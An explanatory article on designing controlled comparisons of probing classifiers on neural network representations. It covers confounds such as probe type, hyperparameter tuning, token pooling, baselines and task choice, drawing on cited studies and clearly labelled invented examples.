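# Controlled comparisons of probing classifiers: experimental design and confounds

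## What a probe is and what a comparison of two probes asks

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal vectors to test whether some property of the input can be read from them. For example, researchers might train a probe to predict the tense of a sentence's main verb from a language model's vectors. If the probe predicts tense well on new sentences, the vectors carry tense in a form that a simple classifier can use. Köhn (2015), in *What’s in an Embedding?*, trained linear classifiers on single word vectors in seven languages to predict properties such as part of speech, gender and tense. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached linear classifiers, which they named probes, to the layers of image-recognition networks. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can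 cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, then built ten probing tasks for sentence vectors, which later studies have reused.

Researchers can learn little from a single probe score, and they draw most of their conclusions from comparing two. Knowing what goes into one score helps in understanding what such a comparison tests.

### From a frozen network to a score

For their tense task, for example, Conneau and colleagues took sentences of 5 to 28 words from a corpus of books and used an automatic parser to label each main verb as present or past. The training set has 100,000 sentences and the validation and test sets have 10,000 each, all half present and half past. No target verb form occurs in more than one set, so memorizing in training that "said" is past doesn't help a probe on the test set.

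The researcher takes a trained network and freezes its weights. She runs every sentence through it and keeps the output of one chosen layer. If that layer produces one vector per word, she also needs a readout rule, such as averaging, to combine them into a single vector. The network, layer and readout rule together form the encoder, and its output vector, h, is the representation. She then trains a classifier on the representations and labels of the training set, uses the validation set to choose its settings (such as how heavily to penalise large weights), and counts how many labels it predicts correctly on the test set. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers because they take a reading without altering what they measure.

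The most common simple probe is linear. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write it as

softmax(Ah + b)

where A is a matrix with one row of weights per label and b holds one offset per label. Ah + b therefore gives one number per label. The softmax function exponentiates these numbers and divides each by their total, which turns them into probabilities. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe puts a hidden layer in between. With one hidden layer it is

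softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))

where W₁ maps the representation to the hidden units, g sets every negative value to zero, and W₂ maps the hidden units to the labels. (Hewitt and Liang leave out the offsets here for brevity.) The function g does the real work: without it, W₂ and W₁ would multiply out to a single matrix and the probe would be linear again.

A linear probe divides the space of representations into convex regions, one per label, as Köhn proves for his classifiers. A high linear score therefore means that the vectors for each label mostly lie in one convex region. An MLP probe can also succeed when the vectors for a label lie in several separate regions, or in a single region that is not convex.

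A probe's score measures how easily a classifier of its kind can extract the property from the vector, not how much information the vector contains. Each layer of a network works only from what earlier layers pass on, so information about the input can be lost between layers but never added. Yet when Alain and Bengio put linear probes on ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error rate fell almost steadily with depth, from 94 percent after the first block to 31 percent after the last. The later layers had rearranged the information so that a linear classifier could extract it.

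Removal experiments address a separate question, whether the network itself uses the property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained linear probes on the vectors from which the language model BERT predicts words, deleted the directions those probes relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. A probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85.1 percent accuracy, against 59.3 for guessing, but deleting that information barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0 to 94.2 percent. Deleting fine-grained part-of-speech tags cut it from 94.1 to 12.3. Some of that drop came from deleting so many directions (585), since deleting as many random ones lowered accuracy to 56.5. The rest of the drop is the evidence that BERT uses the tags. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026),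 in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar difference in Gemma-2-9B, a newer language model. Deleting features that mattered both to a truth probe and to the model's True/False answer flipped up to 27 percent of answers, whereas deleting features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 percent. With a smaller set of features and five resamples of the data, the averages were 10.5 and 5.9 percent. A probe can therefore decode a property that the network makes little use of, and a comparison of probe scores measures only how well the property can be decoded.

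### Why 87.8 is neither high nor low

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, asks whether a hypothetical probing score of 87.8 is high or low. The number alone is not enough to tell because, in his account, a score depends on the probe, the probed network, the data the network learned from, and the labelled data for the probe. He writes this as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), where f is the probed network. Most of what follows uses the notation of a later paper, in which f is the probe.

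| Ingredient of the score | Belinkov | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | g | f |
| Probed network, at layer l | f_l | E, the encoder |
| Data the network learned from | D_O | part of E |
| Labelled data for the probe | D_P | part of T, the task |

Conneau and colleagues used a linear probe on the tense task and got a score of 87.8 from an encoder that had learned to translate English into French, compared with 50.0 for always guessing the same tense. Averaging ready-made word vectors, with no sentence encoder, also scored 87.8, and the translation encoder's architecture with random weights, fed the same word vectors, scored 88.7. Training on translation therefore seems to have added nothing that this probe could detect.

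Conneau and colleagues estimate a ceiling of 85.0 for the task, because one of them checked 200 of the parser's labels and found 85% of them correct. A perfect reader would disagree with the faulty labels, so the score of 87.8 is higher than such a reader should get. The comparison is weak evidence, since an estimate from 200 sentences has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

In the named-entity data that Elazar and colleagues used, 86.1 percent of words have the most common label, so a probe that scored 87.8 percent on that data would have learned almost nothing.

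Belinkov concludes that absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to support, but that relative claims are within reach. That seems right, though a relative claim still depends on every ingredient in the table. The network's training data is the easiest ingredient to forget because it has no letter of its own in the notation used here. Swapping one language model for another also changes the training text, and Belinkov warns that claims about models get confused with facts about their datasets in this way.

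### Two configurations with one task

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, give the comparison a formal shape. Their main concern is how many examples a reliable comparison needs, but the definitions are useful on their own. A probing configuration is a triple {T, E, f}. T is the probing task, for instance telling past from present on a given dataset; E is the encoder, for instance the eleventh layer of BERT; and f is the probe. A comparison problem is a pair of configurations,

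{T, E_A, f_A} and {T, E_B, f_B}

and T has no subscript because it is the same in both. It has to be. A score of 80 on a task with two labels and a score of 80 on a task with 45 labels do not lie on a common scale, and the significance test that Zhu and colleagues use needs both probes' answers to the same test items.

They offer three questions as examples of comparison problems:

- Which language model encodes a given linguistic signal in the form that is easier to extract?
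- Does pretraining a network under setting A lead to higher probing scores than pretraining it under setting B?
- Is a simple probe, such as a logistic regression, more accurate than a more complicated one, such as an MLP with hidden layers?

Logistic regression is the statistical name for the linear probe. The questions about language models and pretraining both concern E, but two language models may have almost nothing in common, while two pretraining settings can in principle differ in a single respect. The question about simple and complicated probes concerns f.

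Zhu and colleagues remark that the two configurations usually differ in only one of E and f, "to avoid confounds". A confound is something that changes along with the component under study and could explain the difference in scores. Their definition doesn't require changing only one, so a pair that differs in both E and f is still a comparison problem, though a hard one to interpret. In a controlled comparison, the task stays the same and only the encoder or the probe changes.

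### An invented example

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether BERT encodes some property better than plain word vectors do. An MLP probe on BERT's vectors scores 90, and a linear probe on averaged word vectors scores 84. (Scores in this example are invented unless attributed to a named study.) The six-point difference may not be due to BERT alone, because the two probes also differ.

The cause of the gap is still unknown because the encoder and the probe changed together. The table lists explanations that would each produce such a gap and shows what happens to each when the researcher changes one component at a time. "Removed" means the explanation could not account for a gap in that comparison.

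| Possible explanation | Change only the encoder | Change only the probe |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's vectors make the property easier to extract | open | removed |
| BERT's vectors are longer (768 numbers against 300) | open | removed |
| BERT learned from different text | open | removed |
| The MLP fits boundaries that a linear probe cannot | removed | open |
| The MLP has more room to memorise training examples | mostly removed | open |
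| The researcher tuned the MLP with more care | removed, if she tunes both runs alike | open |
| The test set is small and the gap is luck | open | open |

The same kind of probe is not the same size on both encoders, because its number of parameters depends on the length of the vectors. For a task with two labels, a logistic regression has 301 parameters on vectors of 300 numbers and 769 on vectors of 768. Moving from a linear probe to an MLP adds far more. With the 20 hidden units that Zhu and colleagues used, an MLP probe on BERT has 15,401 parameters. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks can measure how much a probe of a given size memorises.

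To make the controlled comparisons the researcher needs two scores she does not have yet. Call the score of BERT with the linear probe x, and the score of the averaged word vectors with the MLP probe y. The original gap then splits into two parts:

90 − 84 = (90 − x) + (x − 84)

The first bracket changes only the probe, with BERT held fixed, and the second changes only the encoder, with the linear probe held fixed. The original two scores are equally consistent with x being 89 or 85. If x is 89, the encoder accounts for five of the six points. If x is 85, the probe accounts for five, and BERT leads by only one point when both encoders use the linear probe.

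Changing only the probe can shift the score by more than the invented gap, but the size of the effect depends on the task. Conneau and colleagues ran both kinds of probe on the same averaged word vectors. The MLP raised the score from 87.8 to 89.1 on the tense task, about a fifth of the invented gap, and from 54.8 to 66.6 on the sentence-length task, nearly twice the gap. The researcher therefore cannot assume that her probe effect is small.

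The score y matters as well, because the gap can also be split as (90 − y) + (y − 84), where the first term is the effect of changing the encoder under the MLP probe. The two splits give the same lead for BERT only if 90 − y equals x − 84, that is, if x and y add up to 174, which need not be the case. If both are 84, for example, BERT has no lead under the linear probe but leads by six points under the MLP, because switching to the MLP adds six points for BERT and none for the word vectors. The difference between the encoders then depends on the probe, which is called an interaction, and "BERT is six points better" is true only for the MLP probe.

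In the best case, x = 89 and y = 85, BERT would lead by five points under either probe, so the probe could not be the reason for the lead. But BERT's vectors would still be longer than the word vectors and come from a network trained on different text, and the four scores don't show how much of the lead is due to either difference.

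## Setting up a comparison that changes one component

The researcher in the invented example knew which scores were missing because she knew that her probe had changed along with her encoder, but other changes are hidden in code. Johny and Sankoorikal (2026), in *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, re-examined a claim about BIOT and CBraMod, two networks that process EEG, the brain's electrical activity measured at the scalp. Dani and Liebe had reported that a short round of extra training on unlabelled recordings improved linear probes' detection of epileptic seizures by 36.2 points for BIOT and 29.5 for CBraMod. Points here are AUROC times 100, where AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 50 means guessing.

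By default, the released code gave the extra training to a network with random weights and then compared it with the pretrained network. The CBraMod probe also read a layer meant for reconstructing the input signal. Dropout, which zeroes random parts of a network's activity and normally runs only during training, was switched on for this probe. Johny and Sankoorikal started from the pretrained weights in both cases, read the encoder's output and switched dropout off. The gains became −0.6 and +0.01 points. They found no settings that reproduced the published table as a whole, so these faults may not explain every number in it.

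### Write the claim as a difference

A researcher can catch most such changes by listing what feeds the score before she runs anything, and the list starts from the claim. "BERT encodes tense better than word vectors do" becomes

R(T, E_A, f) − R(T, E_B, f)

where R is the test score averaged over repeated trainings of the probe, T is the tense dataset with its split and metric, E_A is one layer of BERT with a rule for pooling its vectors, E_B is the averaged word vectors, and f is a linear probe. For a claim about probes she writes R(T, E, f_A) − R(T, E, f_B) instead. The sentence in words leaves the layer, the pooling rule and the probe open. She has to fill in each of them to write the formula.

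### Sort what feeds the score

Next she decides how to treat each ingredient. For a comparison of encoders, a reasonable plan is:

| Ingredient | Treatment | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Vary | The component under study |
| Examples, split, label set | Hold identical | Drop any example that either encoder cannot process from both |
| Metric | Hold identical | Choose it before seeing scores |
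| Alignment of words to tokens | Hold the rule identical | The tokens themselves differ between networks |
| Layer, token position, pooling | Hold the rule identical, or choose by the same procedure | These belong to the encoder |
| Feature standardisation | Same procedure | Compute means and spreads on each encoder's own training vectors |
| Kind of probe | Hold identical | For example, linear |
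| Penalty, learning rate, stopping point | Tune by the same procedure | Use the validation set only |
| Tuning budget | Hold identical | Same number of settings tried, same maximum training time |
| Probe's starting weights, order of examples | Randomise | Use the same list of seeds for both encoders |

In a comparison of probes, she holds the network and its readout identical and varies the kind of probe.

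Word alignment looks like a minor entry, but it can outweigh the difference between two networks. Language models split many words into several tokens, so a probe for a property of words needs a rule that turns several vectors into one. *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) gives probe accuracies for two multilingual models under two such rules:

| Rule | mT5 | ByT5 | Lead of ByT5 |
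|---|---|---|---|
| Vector of the word's last token | 82.57 | 82.86 | 0.29 |
| Average over the word's tokens | 75.28 | 76.40 | 1.12 |

When both models use the same rule, they differ by about a point or less. mT5 would lead by 6.2 points if it used the last token and ByT5 used the average, and ByT5 would lead by 7.6 points if the rules were swapped.

Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, distinguish between the common effect of such a choice, which shifts all systems' scores alike, and its differential effect, which shifts some more than others. Moving from the average to the last token adds 7.3 points for mT5 and 6.5 for ByT5. Most of that gain is common and cancels out when both models use the same rule, but the 0.8-point difference is differential and remains. Researchers can only try more than one rule and report whether the same model stays ahead.

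*Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (2021) compares fixed rules for combining a word's tokens, such as taking the first or last token, with small networks that learn how to combine them. If such a network learns from the probing labels, it is part of the probe rather than the encoder, and its parameters count towards the probe's size.

### What "the same classifier" means

Two linear probes have the same form, but training each one requires choosing a penalty on large weights, a learning rate and a stopping point. "The same classifier" can mean either that the researcher used identical settings on both encoders or that she ran an identical search on each and used the settings it found for that encoder.

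Using the same penalty for both encoders, instead of tuning it for each, can greatly change the measured gap between them. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) trained linear probes to locate people and animals in computer-drawn scenes from the vectors of DINOv3-B/16, an image encoder. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in position that a probe predicts. With the penalty fixed at 1, the pretrained encoder scored 0.88 and an untrained copy scored 0.33. When they chose the penalty for each encoder by cross-validation, the scores were 0.91 and 0.66. The pretrained encoder's lead fell from 0.55 to 0.25, mainly because the untrained encoder's vectors vary far less, so the fixed penalty had restricted its probe far more.

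Settings tuned on one encoder favour that encoder, and this follows from what tuning is. Let V(E, λ) be the validation score of encoder E under settings λ, and let λ_A and λ_B be the best settings that the search finds for each encoder. By definition, encoder A scores at least as well with λ_A as with λ_B, and encoder B at least as well with λ_B as with λ_A. Therefore

V(E_A, λ_A) − V(E_B, λ_A) ≥ V(E_A, λ_A) − V(E_B, λ_B) ≥ V(E_A, λ_B) − V(E_B, λ_B)

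On the left, both encoders use A's settings. In the middle each uses its own, and on the right both use B's. Equal tuning thus always gives A a lead somewhere between the other two. For example, with these invented validation scores:

| Penalty | Encoder A | Encoder B | Lead of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 82 | 85 | −3 |
| 1 | 86 | 81 | +5 |
| 100 | 80 | 74 | +6 |

A researcher who tunes the penalty on A picks 1 and finds A five points ahead. A researcher who tunes it on B picks 0.01 and finds B three points ahead. If the penalty is tuned separately for each encoder, A leads by one point, 86 to 85. Test scores follow this ordering only approximately, because chance affects which settings score best on the validation set. Copying a default from an earlier paper doesn't solve the problem, because somebody chose that default while working with some encoder.

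The EEG study shows how much of an apparent gain can come from the way the probes are trained. Johny and Sankoorikal first trained every probe with one fixed recipe of ten passes through the data. On recordings from 14 patients in Siena, extra training of BIOT raised the score by 9.2 points. They then repeated the comparison on the same vectors, but searched 30 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for each version of the encoder, with up to 500 passes. The gain shrank to 1.7 points. For two larger amounts of extra training, the gains fell from 21.1 and 21.5 points to 2.4 and 3.1.

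The weak baseline explains the collapse. Without extra training, BIOT scored 51.3 under the fixed recipe, close to guessing, because ten passes were too few to train its probe. After tuning, it scored 73.6. Under the fixed recipe, extra training on random noise gave 7.6 of the 9.2 points, so most of the gain did not depend on brain signals. A small real gain remains possible, since the 95 percent interval around the 1.7 points runs from −1.0 to +4.4 after allowing for overlap between the training sets.

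Fixing the settings can still make sense. Sometimes the settings are part of the claim, as when an engineer will train every probe for ten passes and wants to know which encoder does best under that limit. Fixed settings also leave fewer choices to the researcher and need no validation data. In *Predict and Reconstruct*, Boukhari (2026) compared two encoders with the same architecture and training text, using the same untuned probe configuration for both. The test labels for the tasks are not public, so Boukhari reported scores on the validation sets, and tuning on those sets would have contaminated the results. But the encoders scored 67.6 and 68.7 on the sentiment task, and a gap that small could arise because the configuration suited one encoder better than the other. Setting aside part of the training data would have allowed Boukhari to tune the probes without contaminating the validation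 scores.

Tuning also takes a lot of compute. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues, 2021) calculates the number of probes to train by multiplying the numbers of representations, tasks, kinds of probe and settings. Two encoders, one task, two kinds of probe and 30 settings require 120 probes, before any repeats with new seeds. This amount of compute is still manageable, since *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) ran the same 30-step automatic search on each of 169 pretrained image models.

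An equal search can still be unfair if its range suits one encoder better. In the EEG study, 864 of the 1,010 selected probes had settings at the edge of the search range, so better settings may have lain outside it. Johny and Sankoorikal therefore also fitted logistic regressions with a solver whose convergence they could check. None of the eight comparisons showed a gain, although three were too imprecise to rule one out. Solvers of this kind also have fewer settings to tune. In *geo-eval-harness* (2026), a test suite for satellite-image models, replacing the Adam optimiser with one that needs no learning-rate search cut total search time 52-fold.

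Equal tuning is the better default for a claim about what a linear probe can extract from a representation, because the result should not depend on which encoder somebody tuned first. The researcher should widen the search range until neither encoder's best settings sit at its edge. If fixed settings give a very different result, the researcher should report that too, because it means one encoder's vectors are easier to train on, even if they don't support a better probe after tuning.

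### First token in one model, last token in the other

The readout raises the same problem as the settings. Suppose a researcher compares BERT, an encoder-only model, with a decoder-only model of the kind behind most chatbots. In BERT, every token can draw on every other, and researchers usually read the vector of a special marker at the start of the text. In a decoder-only model, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so researchers usually read the last token, which can draw on the whole text. If she follows both conventions, she changes the token position along with the network.

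She cannot fix this by reading the first token in both. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on three decoder-only models, with the data, layer and scoring method held constant. Averaged over 17 properties of text, such as academic tone and toxicity, the AUROC was 50.2 for the first token, 76.4 for the last token, 77.0 for the mean over all tokens and 78.0 for the best rule. *Monkey Jump* (2026) reports a similar gap, with linear probes 47 to 57 percent accurate at the earliest position tested and 82 to 90 percent accurate at the position nearest the end.

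Probes scored around 40 on at least four of the properties in Agarwal's benchmark, clearly below guessing. This lowers the averages and suggests a problem with the data or the way the probes were tested. The comparison also uses the layer on which mean pooling did best, which favours mean pooling just as tuning the settings for it would, although the ranking of rules hardly changed on other layers. Neither problem could produce the 26-point gap between the first and last tokens, but both matter more for the gap of less than one point between the last token and the mean.

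Other studies disagree about which of the usual rules is best:

- In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), the last token and the mean did about equally well in early layers of decoder-only models, but the last token generally did better in deeper ones.
- In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token was best for detecting environmental content, and taking the maximum of each number across tokens was best for social and governance content.
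- Kutluozen and colleagues found that their image encoder's summary token was better for locating people (R² of 0.89 against 0.77 for averaged image patches) and the average was better for locating animals (0.91 against 0.87).

The best readout therefore depends on the layer and the property, and no single rule is neutral. The researcher can separate the two components by crossing them, that is, by running every readout on both models. The scores here are invented:

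| Readout | Encoder-only | Decoder-only | Lead of encoder-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 88 | 50 | +38 |
| Last token | 83 | 86 | −3 |
| Mean over tokens | 87 | 81 | +6 |

Her original comparison gave the encoder-only model a two-point lead, 88 to 86. The table splits this lead into a five-point gain from reading that model's first token instead of its last, and a three-point loss from replacing the decoder with the encoder-only model while reading the last token in both. The first row is of little use because the decoder computes its first token's representation without any of the text that follows. The other two rows favour different models, and both are biased. Averaging a decoder's tokens includes early ones computed from only a few words, while BERT isn't trained to use its last word as a summary. She could claim a lead that holds for either readout only if these two rows favoured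 the same model, so any claim she makes has to name the readout.

She can also treat the readout as a setting and choose it for each model on the validation set, from the same list of options. If the validation scores resemble those in the table, she will select the first token for one model and the last for the other, as in her original comparison. The comparison then shows which model does better with its best readout from that list. She can choose the layer in the same way, but trying every layer would give a 48-layer model more attempts than a 12-layer one, so she should try the same number in each, for instance at a quarter, half, three quarters and the full depth.

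Prompts can introduce a further difference. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) describes a method that prompts a decoder to summarize a sentence in one word and takes the vector at the end of the prompt. This can give usable sentence vectors, but the decoder receives text that BERT does not. The two models usually differ in size and training as well. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) provides encoder-only and decoder-only models in matching sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, which removes at least the difference in size.

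### Set a floor and a ceiling

A difference in score between two encoders means little if both have failed. Johny and Sankoorikal found such a case when they rescaled BIOT's input to match its original training. On the patients that Dani and Liebe had used, extra training then raised the score by 8.8 points under the fixed recipe, but every version of the encoder scored below 42, which is worse than guessing. After tuning, every version scored above 72, and the gain from extra training was 0.6 points.

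Belinkov lists the usual lower baselines: always guessing the most common label, a probe on simpler vectors such as word vectors, and a probe on the same network with random weights. Beating the most common label shows that the probe extracts something, beating the probe on word vectors shows that the network adds something to the words themselves, and beating the probe on the random-weight network shows that training contributed. For an upper bound, Belinkov mentions human performance, the best published result, and a network trained directly on the probing task without frozen vectors. The last is often the most practical because the researcher can train it on the same data and split.

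With both bounds, she can judge how large a difference is. Khaous and Wisniewski did this for speech models, using a similarity measure instead of a probe. They compared the distances between vowels inside each model with the distances between the same vowels in acoustic measurements. Untrained networks scored 0.50, and comparing the acoustic measurements with themselves gave almost exactly 1. Pretrained models scored 0.90, and simple sound spectra, which involve no learning, scored 0.85. On a scale from the untrained networks' score to a perfect score, the pretrained models were at about 80 percent and the spectra at about 71 percent.

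### Save every prediction and fix the rule

For each test example, the researcher should save the true label, each probe's prediction and confidence, and the seed. Average scores don't show how often two probes disagree. Suppose two probes score 90 and 88 percent on 1,000 examples. The better probe may have got 20 examples right that the other got wrong, and none wrong that the other got right. Those counts could also be 120 and 100. The lead is two points in both cases, but the first is much stronger evidence of a real difference. Tests for paired answers, such as McNemar's, require these counts, which the researcher can't recover from the averages.

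She should also decide what will count as a difference before she looks at any test score. Johny and Sankoorikal use three verdicts for their tuned probes. They call a result a gain if the average difference exceeds three points and its 95 percent interval excludes zero. They call two encoders equivalent if the 90 percent interval lies entirely within three points of zero. They call anything else unresolved, which keeps researchers from treating a small, noisy experiment as proof that two encoders are equal.

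The margin strongly affects how many comparisons count as equivalent. Allowing for overlapping training sets, 12 of their 18 comparisons are equivalent with a margin of three points, 6 with two points, and only 2 with one point. A researcher who picks the margin after seeing the results can get almost any of these counts. Agarwal set the smallest detectable difference in advance at 5 points of AUROC. The best pooling rule beat the last token by an average of 1.6 points, well short of that threshold. Agarwal's conclusion that the last token is worse rests on how the rules ranked across properties and models, and on leads of 4 to 11 points for properties of medium difficulty.

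### Why the task has to stay the same

Everything so far assumes that T is identical in both configurations. If a linear probe on BERT scores 90 on tense and 70 on sentence length, the gap may come from differences between the tasks rather than from how well BERT encodes each property. Sentence length may be harder to predict, or it may have more labels, which lowers the score from guessing. The balance between labels may also differ, and an uneven balance raises the score from guessing, as it did in Elazar and colleagues' named-entity data.

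A dataset is also an imperfect proxy for the task it is named after, as Belinkov stresses, and researchers have rarely studied how the choice of probing dataset affects results. In the EEG data, for example, the standard preparation script labels a ten-second window as a seizure only if a seizure starts or ends inside it. Johny and Sankoorikal found 114 ordinary test windows that contained seizure activity, 70 of which the script had labelled negative. A probe trained on these labels learns to detect the starts and ends of seizures more than the seizures themselves.

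The test set also contained only two patients. On those two, an untrained BIOT beat the pretrained one by 35.8 points under the fixed recipe. Correcting the probe's training labels reduced the lead only to 30.9 points. When Johny and Sankoorikal rotated through five groups of test patients, the untrained model's advantage disappeared. Both versions of the experiment were called "seizure detection", but they gave opposite impressions of what pretraining had done. Keeping the dataset fixed makes a comparison fair for that dataset, and testing the same property on a second dataset shows whether the result extends beyond the first.

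A claim across tasks needs a different design. One option is to put each score on a scale between that task's own floor and ceiling:

(R − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Expressing scores as a percentage of the range between a lower and an upper bound helps only if the bounds are good. On the tense task, averaged word vectors beat Conneau and colleagues' estimated upper bound, so they would score 108 percent.

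Another option is to compare gains. The researcher runs the same two encoders on both tasks and asks whether E_A's lead over E_B is larger on one than on the other:

[R(T₁, E_A, f) − R(T₁, E_B, f)] − [R(T₂, E_A, f) − R(T₂, E_B, f)]

Each bracket is a controlled comparison, so difficulty that a task poses equally to both encoders cancels out. Which gain is larger can still depend on the scale. If E_A raises accuracy from 60% to 70% on one task and from 90% to 95% on the other, the first gain is twice as large in percentage points, but it removes only a quarter of the errors, while the second removes half. A claim that the encoder helps more with one property should hold on both scales, and on several datasets for each property.

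Khaous and Wisniewski compared speech models across 15 languages. Each language has its own vowels, so each is something like a separate task. When they varied which recordings and vowel categories entered the comparison, the rankings of models were stable, but the rankings of languages were not.

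## Comparing encoders that were trained in different ways

A network results from many decisions, and swapping one published model for another changes most of them at once. The base version of BERT and the smallest version of GPT-2, a decoder-only language model from 2019, look well matched, since both have 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. They still differ in all of these ways:

| | BERT | GPT-2 |
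|---|---|---|
| Main objective | Fill in hidden tokens (masked language modelling) | Predict the next token (causal language modelling) |
| Context for each token | Both directions | Earlier tokens only |
| Training text | Wikipedia and books | Web pages linked from Reddit |
| Amount of text | About 16 GB | About 40 GB |
| Tokeniser | About 30,000 tokens | About 50,000 tokens |

If a linear probe extracts some property better from BERT, any of the differences in these rows could be the reason. An engineer choosing between the two models doesn't need to know which, but a researcher can't use this comparison to determine whether models learn the property from masked language modelling.

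### Four objectives, one source of text

Before BERT, researchers had compared ELMo, word vectors from a language model, with CoVe, word vectors from a translation model, but the two were trained on different corpora. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared training objectives while holding the quantity and genre of the text constant. They trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on four objectives: translating English into German, language modelling, reproducing the input sentence (autoencoding), and generating a neighbouring sentence (skip-thought). They left a fifth LSTM untrained, with random weights.

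Zhang and Bowman took their text from a 2016 translation competition. They trained encoders for every objective on 1 million and on 5 million sentences from the same parallel corpus. For the objectives that need no translations, they added English news discussions to reach 15 and 63 million sentences. Most of the encoders had two layers and vectors of 1,000 numbers, 500 from reading the sentence forwards and 500 from reading it backwards. For the bidirectional language model, they joined two separately trained models, one for each direction, to get vectors of the same size.

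Zhang and Bowman used an MLP with 1,000 hidden units as the probe and about 50,000 sentences from the Wall Street Journal as its data. The two tasks were part-of-speech tagging, with 45 tags, and supertagging, with 1,327 tags that describe how a word combines with the words around it. Supertagging therefore depends more on sentence structure. They also repeated the probing with 10 percent and 1 percent of the probe's training sentences. The table gives accuracies for the encoders trained on 5 million sentences. Each accuracy is for the better layer and, where the network had a decoder, for the better of the versions with and without attention (a mechanism that lets the decoder consult every input word).

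| Encoder | Part of speech: all data | 10% | 1% | Supertags: all data | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional language model | 96.6 | 95.7 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 89.6 | 83.0 |
| Translation | 96.0 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 88.9 | 81.2 |
| Skip-thought | 94.3 | 92.1 | 86.0 | 88.6 | 83.7 | 75.1 |
| Autoencoder | 92.1 | 89.6 | 81.1 | 83.7 | 77.9 | 68.7 |
| Untrained | 93.8 | 90.6 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 77.0 | 62.0 |
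| Most common tag for each word | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 62.3 |

The bidirectional language model scores higher than the translation model in every column, and still does when both are trained on 1 million sentences. More training data can't explain the lead, because the language model trained on 1 million sentences (96.4 and 92.5 with all the probe data) also beats translation trained on 5 million and skip-thought trained on 63 million.

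The same experiment shows that unmatched training data can reverse the result of a comparison. When translation and skip-thought encoders are both trained without attention on 1 million sentences, the translation encoder scores 5.7 points higher on supertags (90.1 to 84.4). But a skip-thought encoder trained on 63 million sentences scores 0.2 points higher than that translation encoder.

When probes are trained on all the data, the untrained encoder is only 2.8 points behind the language model on parts of speech and 7.2 behind on supertags. With 1 percent of the data, the gaps grow to 19.5 and 21.0 points. Zhang and Bowman argue that a random LSTM still mixes the neighbouring words into each vector, and that a probe with enough examples can memorise which word combinations go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to predict a nearby word from a single vector. Untrained encoders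 did better on this task than every trained one, which fits their explanation.

The amount of probe data changes whether training appears to help. The autoencoder scores below the untrained encoder on both tasks with all the probe data, but more than six points above it with 1 percent of it. A study that used only one amount would have reported only one of these results.

The conclusion in the paper's title needs some qualification. With 5 million sentences and all the probe data, the language model leads the translation model by 0.4 points on supertags. Removing attention from the translation model lowers its score by 1.0 point, so that design choice matters more than the choice between the two objectives. Reading direction matters far more. A forward-only language model with vectors of the same length and the same training text scores 84.0 on supertags, 8.2 points below translation. Even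 the untrained encoder, which reads in both directions, scores higher. Language modelling therefore beat translation only when the language model could use the words on both sides. Zhang and Bowman also point out that a language model learns by predicting at every word, as a tagging probe does, which may favour it on these two tasks.

### Translation in two architectures

Zhang and Bowman kept the kind of network nearly constant. In *A Comparison of Language Modeling and Translation as Multilingual Pretraining Objectives*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2024) also varied the architecture. They used transformers, the kind of network that BERT and GPT-2 are built on.

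Li and colleagues needed text that offered both matching sentence pairs for translation and whole documents for causal language modelling. They used United Nations documents and film subtitles in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. A document that exists in all six languages could supply 15 language pairs, and using them all would repeat its content many times. They therefore assigned each document to whichever available pair had the least text so far and discarded its other pairs. They also dropped any document without a usable translation. They used each remaining document exactly once under each kind of objective, for a total of about 196 million training sentences.

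They trained five models with the same tokeniser, number of layers and vector length. Two have separate stacks of layers for reading and for writing. One of these learned to restore damaged text (denoising), and the other learned to translate. The remaining three have a single stack. One learned by masked language modelling and one by causal language modelling, and the last learned to predict a sentence followed by its translation. The English probing accuracies are:

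| Architecture | Objective | Sentiment | Named entities | Part of speech | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stacks | Denoising | 42.9 | 82.7 | 78.9 | 48.6 |
| Two stacks | Translation | 46.7 | 89.5 | 92.2 | 60.5 |
| One stack | Causal | 35.1 | 80.3 | 69.1 | 42.3 |
| One stack | Masked | 34.3 | 78.8 | 37.9 | 45.6 |
| One stack | Causal, with translation | 29.7 | 79.1 | 63.0 | 38.4 |

(The inference task asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.)

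In the two-stack models, translation scores 13.3 points higher than denoising on parts of speech, and it scores higher on every task in all six languages. In the single-stack models, adding translations lowers the English score on all four tasks. Li and colleagues tentatively conclude that the best objective depends on the architecture. This is an interaction like the one in the invented example, but between the encoder's objective and its architecture instead of between encoder and probe.

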